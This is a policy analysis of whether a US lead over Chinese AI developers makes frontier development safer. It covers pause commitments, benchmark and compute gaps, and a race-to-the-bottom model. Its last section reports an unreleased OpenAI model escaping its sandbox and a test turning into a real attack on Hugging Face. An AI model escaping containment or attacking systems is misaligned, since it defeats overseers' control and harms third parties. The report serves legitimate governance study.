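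*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says more bluntly that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI adds that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards, but describes its own first reaction as rather negative. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". As Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out, the old policy did have an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead, so it was not quite unconditional. But now the rule itself, and not just an exception to it, depends on what competitors do.

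Anthropic put its new conditional promises in an appendix, and one of them applies when it is in the lead. The promise takes effect if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic then promises to require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

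A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI research done by AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress. In July Anthropic clarified that keeping progress steady does not count, even if progress would have slowed badly without AI's help. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August, so the first test was still some way from being met.

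| Promise or rule | What triggers it | Must the company be ahead? | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful project is close to AGI first | No, it must be behind | Stops competing and helps |
| OpenAI on competitors' releases | A competitor releases a dangerous system with weaker safeguards | No | May loosen its own safeguards |
| OpenAI on Critical models | Its own model reaches the Critical level | No | Halts development until it has specified safeguards |
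| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model and no competitor soon will | Yes | Delays until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Anthropic among careful competitors | All competitors with such models can show that they are safe | No | Delays until it is at least as safe as they are |

Anthropic's lead promise is the closest thing in these documents to Amodei's idea of spending a lead, but it applies only if Anthropic has a significant lead over every competitor, including American ones. Anthropic could be five years ahead of China, and the promise would not require a delay if OpenAI were one month behind. A recruit who joined because of China might reasonably expect a long lead over China to make her employer slow down, but Anthropic has not promised that.

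Anthropic also does not say in its promise how many months make a lead significant, or what counts as "soon". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision about whether a model's risks are acceptable. If the company wants to go ahead mainly because others are creating the same danger, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic has revised it four times since February.

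In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and its current policy says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer. But any company is free to pause, and a recruit cannot hold her employer to an intention to consider pausing.

### A pause by one company

In June 2026, Anthropic explained why it is reluctant to promise more in *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute. It says that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check each other. Anthropic expects it would join such a pause if the means of checking existed. It says that a single lab could pause immediately, but that this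 would achieve much less because it would change the front-runner without starting the wider discussion the world needs.

Newspapers overstated this. Dawn reported in its headline that Anthropic was urging AI labs to pause, but the company had asked for the option of a pause and promised research on how to make one work. It considers checking compliance especially difficult. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever secretly continues while the others stop may take the lead. Anthropic also says that a credible agreement must specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The world has built such systems for other weapons, but it took decades.

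Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing suggests a reason for Anthropic to prefer a pause that also binds competitors, since investors would strongly dislike one that bound only Anthropic, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

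Is it true that a pause by one lab would only change who is in front? That depends on how far ahead the lab is. If a company has a lead of L months over its nearest competitor and pauses for P months while everyone else continues at the same speed, its remaining lead is

L − P

The front-runner changes only if P is larger than L. Suppose A, B and C are American companies, and A is two months ahead of B, three months ahead of C and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer.

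| Who pauses | For how long | Who is in front afterwards | A's lead over the Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month | A | 8 months |
| A | 3 months | B | 6 months |
| A, B and C | 3 months | A | 6 months |
| A, B and C | 12 months | The Chinese developer | 3 months behind |

Anthropic's claim is correct for a company in A's position that wants to pause for three months or more, but wrong for a company with a clear lead over everybody, which could pause for less time than its lead and still be ahead when it resumed. Anthropic implicitly accepts this in its scaling policy, because its promise about a lead would make no sense if a pause by one company achieved nothing.

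Anthropic's insistence that several countries take part is also too strong for short pauses. In the example, the three American companies could stop together for three months, or even eight, without an agreement with Beijing. They need China's agreement only for a pause longer than their lead over it. So if China is far behind, a useful pause requires agreement only among American companies and the American government, which is much easier to reach than agreement between two rival states. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, called for frontier labs to act collectively on pacing, for governments to change the labs' incentives and help monitor them, and for international collaboration.

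In practice, the numbers would be less neat. Researchers at a paused company might leave for one that was still training models. But Chinese developers who rely on distillation would have nothing new to copy during an American pause, so they might slow down too.

A company might do some good by stopping even if it would lose its place. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, has said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might persuade the public that the danger was real and lead to regulation, or people might laugh at "crazy safety doomers" and continue the race. He calls this a difficult political judgement. Anthropic treats the question as settled, stating confidently that a lone pause would not start a wider discussion.

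### What recruits say about their reasons

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is Carlsmith's detailed, candid and signed account of why he joined the company. He says that working there might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He thought his background suited him to the technical and philosophical problem of designing Claude's character. He had also written about frontier companies from the outside for years, and expected to learn a lot from working inside one, even if he did not stay.

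One objection Carlsmith considers is that most of the danger comes from AI that disobeys its instructions, so writing better instructions may not help much. He has some sympathy with this but thinks the work is worth trying. Another is that worried people should try to restrain AI development from outside, because the companies will resist restraint. Carlsmith supports restraint, but replies that much of its value lies in buying time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He also thinks people inside a company can help bring restraint about. He has no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI, but he joined the company anyway.

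His explanation barely relies on democracies being first. He mentions AI-powered authoritarianism only in passing, when comparing himself with his new colleagues. He thinks he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic and expects to emphasise it more relative to threats such as authoritarianism, though he cares about those too.

Carlsmith also admits to more ordinary motives, which have nothing to do with China either. In a reply to a reader who thought he should refuse shares in the company, he says he wants to donate money, but also values security, freedom in his later career, and being able to help his family and perhaps raise children. He planned to take the shares for the time being and keep thinking about it. He acknowledges that staff who own shares could lose a lot of money if the company chose safety, especially if it dropped out of the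 race. Another Anthropic employee answered that shares hardly affected their own judgement, and that their friends, their stable, high-status job and the feeling of being in the know were stronger sources of bias.

One philosopher's views can't represent those of thousands of engineers, and someone hired to think about Claude's character may care less about geopolitics than someone who builds data centres. Some people with a safety background, such as Aschenbrenner, do put democracies first, but he was telling other people what their duty was, not explaining why he had taken a job.

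Carlsmith relies on a rival when he defends companies like his for trying to build superintelligence at all, though he warns that people who simply want to be part of the action can abuse the excuse that someone else will build it. He also considers whether Anthropic should stop on its own, as an example of the policy it would like everyone to follow, and rejects the idea because some developers plan to continue whatever anyone else does. He does not say that these developers are Chinese. As long as some of them are American, proof that China was years behind would barely change his reasoning.

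## What it means for China to be far behind

A recruit who joined because of China has to know how far behind it is. People use "behind" in four senses, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Capability:** how many months China's best models trail America's
- **Compute:** how much less computing power China's developers can use
- **Adoption:** how much less China's businesses and armed forces do with AI
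- **Intention:** whether China is trying to be first at all

A country can be behind in AI by one measure and ahead by another. Its best model might match one that an American company released six months ago. With a tenth of America's chips, it could run only a tenth as many copies. Yet its factories might already use AI for more of their work than American factories do, and its government might mostly want cheaper cars and shorter hospital queues rather than to win a race. Such a country could truthfully be described as catching up or as hopelessly behind, depending on the measure.

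The current capability gap shows how long America could slow down before China caught up. Compute helps show whether China could then pull ahead. Adoption affects how much power either country would get from its models, and China's intentions affect whether it would try to take advantage of an American pause.

### How testers turn scores into months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 it ran a set of benchmarks (standard tests) on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

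A figure like this starts as a difference in scores. Testers run many models on the same tasks, combine each model's results into one score, and plot the best American scores by model release date. They can then see when American models first did as well as the new Chinese one.

CAISI combines results on hacking ability using a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model has a 50% chance, the higher-scoring one has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance.

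To get from points to months, one needs to know how fast the leader is improving:

lag in months = score gap ÷ points the American frontier gains per month

A shrinking lag in months may only mean that both countries are progressing faster. If a Chinese model is 200 points behind and American models gain 25 points a month, the lag is eight months. If American progress then doubles to 50 points a month and China speeds up enough to keep the gap at 200 points, the lag falls to four months.

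The calculation also measures how long ago America was at China's present level, but a recruit wants to know how long China will need to reach America's present level. The two figures are equal only if China improves as fast as America did. In the first example, the lag is eight months, but the Chinese developer would need ten months to close the gap if it gained 20 points a month, and twenty if chip shortages held it to 10.

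### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Chinese and American scores | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Chinese and American scores | About 3% |
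| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese and American models | Possibly up to 9 months |

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the British institute's estimate. The estimate covers open models, whose weights anyone can download. It indicates China's position only because Chinese developers make most of the best open models.

How far behind China appears depends a great deal on the choice of test, as the results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website or app that people see. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 19 wins for Kimi K3 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published.

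A week after the release, the British and American government testers published a very different result (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most capable American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

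Someone who fears a hostile government should care more about the second result than about websites. But that result covers only one field, and the testers did not convert it into a lag in months.

Percentages are even less useful. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% by October. Such a gap can shrink just because the test has become too easy. If an American model scores 95 out of 100 and a Chinese one scores 89, the gap is about 6%, but the Chinese model makes more than twice as many mistakes.

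The gap also depends on when it is measured, because Chinese developers look closest in the week they release a model, before American companies release theirs. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index in about two months. CAISI also compares only publicly available models, while American companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. Chinese developers may be starting to do the same, since Anthropic says they now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary.

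### Compute: where the 4% comes from

Anthropic's *2028* cites a forecast that the chips made by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will have 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The forecast comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire multiplied the performance of each chip, taken from the two companies' published plans, by an estimate of how many they would make.

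The 4% and 2% come from a deliberately generous case in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire's middle case halves the number of chips, which lowers Huawei's share to under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has since made its own estimate for 2026, based on how much memory Huawei could get for its chips.

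| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's chips | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million | 6.75 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, generous case | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Under 4% |

McGuire's generous case now looks closer to the truth than the middle one. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei made about that many. The higher output barely helps Huawei catch up because its chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip this year does about half as much arithmetic as one Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI says Huawei's share could reach 6% at most.

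Some people in the industry are more impressed by China's progress. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of AI dies (single pieces of silicon) a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China (2026) that China's ability to "yield and scale competitive AI systems is a fact". Nvidia would like to sell more chips in China, so it has an interest in persuading Washington that the controls don't work.

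Counting dies can overstate chip output because an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis' own estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of memory. Epoch AI's work on 2025 suggests that the chip estimate was too low, but Epoch AI agrees that memory is the bottleneck. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

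### Eleven times more compute

Anthropic also writes that America will have roughly 11 times more compute than China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. It attributes this figure only to "one study", so the figure is much harder to check than McGuire's.

The 4% figure compares how much computing power Huawei and Nvidia make, which differs from how much Chinese and American developers can use. Nvidia makes 25 times as much as Huawei, but it sells to the whole world, and Chinese developers also use American chips that they have bought, rented or smuggled. *2028* mentions that federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. American developers also use chips from Google and Amazon.

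McGuire provides a way to turn the elevenfold advantage into time. The compute that developers use to train a frontier model has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, so elevenfold growth takes

log 11 ÷ log 4.2 ≈ 1.7 years

or about 20 months. If both countries spent the same share of their compute on their largest model, China's largest would be about the size of America's from 20 months earlier. That fits Anthropic's hope of a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it is well above the four to nine months that people estimate today. Part of the difference arises because Washington had not yet tightened the controls. For the rest, Chinese developers must be concentrating their chips on fewer models, using them more efficiently, or copying.

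American policy could also shrink the advantage. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The H200 is far better than the chips it had allowed before. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in March that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips (IFP, 2026). That would give Chinese developers about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could supply this year.

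### The November rule on rented chips

*2028* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was legal at the time.

On 15 November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. The rule took effect on 19 November.

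A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot normally has about six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. This is a worst-case forecast for one company, and it is too early to know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

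If the forecast is right, though, the effect would be large. If Moonshot needed a year to do what it used to do in six months, it could fall further behind even with American companies pausing for a few months of every year. But a company that releases less often may improve its model more each time, so release dates are only a rough guide to its progress.

### A follower or a racer?

A follower stays close to the leader by learning from the leader's models, while a racer has enough compute and original research to overtake. The two can be equally far behind today but behave very differently if the leader slows down.

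Suppose a Chinese developer is eight months behind and every American company stops for a year. The developer will finish the year four months ahead if it can keep improving at the previous American pace. If it can only copy, it will at best catch up, because it will run out of better models to learn from. For a recruit who wants time for safety, a rival that can only copy is much less worrying.

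Distillation tends to produce followers because the student model learns from the teacher's answers. To go further, a developer has to run its own experiments. For example, it can have a model attempt many problems and train it on the attempts that succeed, which takes a lot of compute.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers depend on copying. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which the country's AI labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. The Decoder suggested that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did badly at hacking. That would make sense if American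 companies' safeguards left it few hacking examples to copy, but the testers did not establish the cause.

There is also strong evidence that Chinese developers do more than copy. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 at some things, which would not be expected if its developer had only copied Fable 5. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job by itself. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models about three or four times that size. In ChinAI, Ding lists Chinese dependence on distillation among Anthropic's unfounded assumptions, though his reply is mostly about what a crackdown would do to American developers.

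Moonshot's fear of losing overseas compute is some evidence that it does much of its own training. But copying also takes compute, so this doesn't prove that Moonshot could overtake anyone.

The leading Chinese developers probably depend on American models only in part. They have talented researchers with ideas of their own, and they use American models to save time and chips. They are kept from overtaking mainly by a shortage of chips. If Washington allowed Moonshot to buy several hundred thousand H200s, a recruit could no longer count on Moonshot staying behind.

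### Adoption is harder to measure

Nobody has a good measure of how many months one country trails another in using AI, and the available evidence points in both directions.

Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, according to Ding, which suggests that China is behind. He also writes in ChinAI that his forthcoming research finds China lagging well behind America in efficiently sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the armed forces, though many people in Washington assume the opposite. Sales of Chinese models are still small. Z.ai took in only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026), although its revenue had doubled every year since 2022.

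Anthropic reports that the Chinese armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that help coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Ding, however, thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. In written testimony to the Senate, Chhabra pointed out that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice as large as America's, and that it can build more than 200 times as many ships. He also said it added over ten times as much electricity generating capacity as America in 2024.

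China's manufacturing advantages would matter more as AI improved. An advanced model can design a better drone, but somebody still has to build a hundred thousand of them. China could be well behind in office software but ahead in making the things AI designs.

### What China's leaders and developers want

Xi Jinping discussed AI with the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025. Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic, quotes Xi as admitting to a shortage of "basic theory and key core technologies", urging the party to "face up to the gap", and saying that China should "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Chhabra concludes that China is mobilising to catch up with and surpass America, and wants complete dominance of the most critical technologies.

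Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's 2017 national AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative focus on using AI in manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services. He also noted that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. But a government can pursue all these goals without trying to be the first to build powerful AI.

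The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. The 2017 plan also aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so China's leaders clearly want to lead in AI. The accounts differ on whether they want to lead in powerful AI or in useful AI, and Xi's words fit either. Ó hÉigeartaigh's research found no sign of a Chinese race to AGI, which suggests they want to lead in useful AI.

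Chinese developers have been more direct about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was Alibaba's main objective. Technology executives do say such things to attract staff and money, but Moonshot and Z.ai are also training enormous models, as one would expect if they were serious about AGI.

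Spending should be a better guide than speeches to whether China is racing, but it is also ambiguous. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. This could mean that China isn't racing, but McGuire thinks it means that Chinese companies can't buy enough chips to fill the buildings.

The Chinese government also refused to allow imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that America was willing to sell. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips, and less likely a failure to understand how badly China needed chips. Beijing may also have cared more about building up its own chip industry than about having the best model next year, which would suggest it didn't believe the next two years would decide everything.

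### How far behind, in each sense

China's best models are probably four to nine months behind the best publicly available American models in capability, and further behind in hacking. That is not far behind unless the necessary safety work takes only a few months. The American lead would be gone if independent testers found a Chinese model ahead across a broad set of tests, including hacking, and it stayed ahead after the next American releases. A lag of more than a year on the same tests would suggest that the new controls were working.

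China is far behind in compute and will probably remain so until at least 2028 if the United States keeps its export controls in place. Huawei will not replace Nvidia soon. Large sales of H200s to China would change this judgement faster than anything China could do by itself. Weak enforcement of the November rule or a sudden improvement in China's supply of memory would also change it.

China seems to be behind in adopting AI in business software and possibly in military use, but it has a stronger industrial base. This is the least certain of the four judgements. Reliable evidence that Chinese factories or armed forces were getting more out of AI than American ones would reverse it, even if America still had the better models.

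Several Chinese developers want to build powerful AI, and the leadership wants China to be strong in AI and less dependent on America. But there is little evidence that the leadership is setting the pace of China's development of powerful AI in order to be first. The evidence would be much stronger if Beijing pooled the country's scarce chips in one large training project, or started buying every foreign chip it could get at the expense of its own chipmakers.

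## Whether a larger lead makes development safer

A lead of most of a year over Chinese developers would make American AI safer only if American developers took more care because of it. Defenders of the democratic-lead argument expect this because developers with a long lead can lose some time and still be ahead, and because they feel less pressure to cut corners.

### Time to spare, and pressure to hurry

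In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says that the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could easily decide whether superintelligence goes well. He thinks the leader may have to stop for about six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large fraction of its compute to alignment research. With a two-month lead, he writes, "we have no margin at all for safety". A six-month stop would put the leading country four months behind, so he expects it not to stop.

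He considers a lead the main hope, and perhaps the only one, because he thinks a treaty would collapse. Governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain by secretly breaking the agreement. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win.

Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast. Officials who believe that three months could decide the outcome will be reluctant to give up six months for safety work, even if they are 24 months ahead.

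Anthropic focuses more on motives, and claims in *2028* that a close rival discourages caution. It cites evidence about Chinese developers. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by last year, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When CAISI used a common method of getting round a model's safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

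These figures are a good reason to want an American company in front, but they are poor evidence that close competition makes the leader careless, because the American companies kept much stronger safeguards while Chinese developers were close behind. Testing Anthropic's claim would require comparing how the same companies behaved with a short lead and with a long one.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a theoretical model of how a lead could affect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability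 s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

The letter e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by a gap of Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can accept defeat, in which case the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower can expect a payoff of s(1 − e). Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and then it can expect a payoff of about s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if

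s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to

s > Δ ÷ e

A leader that wants to win will therefore not choose a safety level above Δ ÷ e, and it has no reason to go lower. Safety cannot exceed 1, so

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ ÷ e

Armstrong and colleagues also find that a larger lead makes development safer. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of only 0.2, or an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower would overtake it, because the follower's expected payoff would be nearly 0.4 from overtaking and 0.25 from accepting defeat. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

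| Leader's safety | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.25 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Enmity of 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Halving the follower's enmity improves safety as much as doubling the leader's lead. The follower's enmity is what matters here because the leader cuts corners to stay ahead of a rival that dreads losing. If Beijing believed Aschenbrenner's promise to share the benefits of superintelligence and leave China alone, it would have less reason to take risks, and America could be more careful with the same lead. If Beijing expected an American victory to end the Communist Party's rule, America would need a longer lead to be equally careful.

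This model measures the gap in units of the time a team could save by dropping every precaution. Suppose that time is 12 months and enmity is at its maximum of 1. A two-month lead then gives a safety level of 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.17, while a two-year lead gives complete safety. Aschenbrenner's contrast therefore holds up well if the necessary precautions take about a year. If they take 20 years, roughly how long Tegmark would be willing to wait, the two-year lead gives a safety level of only 0.1.

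### When teams don't know who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know each other's capabilities, and teams that don't even know their own. The table uses their formulas, with enmity at 0.5 and each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
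| Each team knows only its own | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular reason to risk cutting safety. A slight cut would raise its chance of winning but also make its AI more dangerous in cases where it would have won anyway. With two teams and these numbers, the harm from the added danger is at least as large as the benefit from the better chance of winning.

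When each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the most risk. In the two-team case, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while a team with 0.9 chooses 0.6. If both teams turn out to be weak, even the winner will have taken few precautions. When teams also know each other's capability, the leader takes risks only if the second team is close. At these settings, this is less dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability, but it can be more dangerous when enmity is strong and differences in capability are large.

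In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described real researchers as close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Today developers publish their test scores and government testers estimate the gap in months, though companies still keep some of their best models secret. If the paper's model is right, knowing the gap is useful when it shows the leader that nobody is close, but dangerous when it shows that the race is tight.

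In most versions of the model, adding teams also makes a disaster more likely, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge or agree on common aims. This supports Aschenbrenner's wish to combine the American labs, as long as combining them does not frighten China into starting a bigger project of its own.

### The gap to the nearest competitor

When there are more than two teams, the relevant lead is the gap between the best team and the second best. For an American company, the second best is usually another American company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

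Suppose again that dropping every precaution would save 12 months, and that enmity is 0.5. An American company is two months ahead of an American competitor and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. Its safety level is

2 ÷ (0.5 × 12) = 0.33

If better export controls pushed the Chinese developer from nine months behind to eighteen, the result would still be 0.33, so the longer lead would not improve safety.

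This calculation assumes that every team minds losing equally, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Suppose the American competitor hardly minds losing and has an enmity of 0.1, while the Chinese developer has an enmity of 1. The American competitor would not overtake the leader even if the leader was completely safe. The Chinese developer would overtake if the leader's safety was above 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. In that case, a longer lead over China would make the leader safer.

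Whether Anthropic's argument about China works therefore depends partly on how much American companies mind losing to one another. Their staff may not mind much as citizens, since the winner would still be subject to American law. But their investors have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, and a company that comes second could lose its customers and its best researchers.

### Delaying a release: Mythos Preview

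The model shows what a leader could do with a lead, but companies may behave differently. Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a leading company limiting a release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs during training suggested it would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment before letting its staff use it widely, in case it damaged the company's own systems. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February. In tests, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

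On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. Through *Project Glasswing*, it gave access to eleven other companies and organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers could get a similar model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use.

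In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), Willison agreed with the restriction but quoted Anthropic's statement that it eventually wanted to deploy such models at scale. Anthropic did so nine weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the public version, Fable 5, had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology.

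Anthropic gave up sales to impose this restriction, which it said its scaling policy had not required. This is some evidence that a company with an unusually capable model will give up revenue for safety. The restriction would have been harder to justify if a competitor had already been selling a model that was just as good at hacking.

But Anthropic delayed a release and did not slow development. Its staff had been using the model since February, and the company was already working on the next generation. Holding back a release can lengthen a lead, because competitors cannot distil a model they cannot use, while its owner can use it to write code and run experiments. Amodei's idea of spending a lead requires the leader to end up less far ahead than it could have been, and nothing Anthropic has published about Mythos Preview shows that this happened.

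### Slowing development

Two later cases come closer. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 did affect training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test models. *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, says that in July a safety test turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

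Liu said OpenAI used the time to improve its monitoring. The new system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Altman still expected to release new models soon, but said the pause would delay later ones. Some people online suspected that OpenAI was using safety to explain a disappointing training run, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it was.

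This pause is hard to attribute to a comfortable lead. Anthropic's revenue was well above OpenAI's in the second quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were unhappy with its slow growth. OpenAI slowed down because of a frightening incident and a model that might have reached a dangerous level of hacking ability. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman talked with staff in September about a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals.

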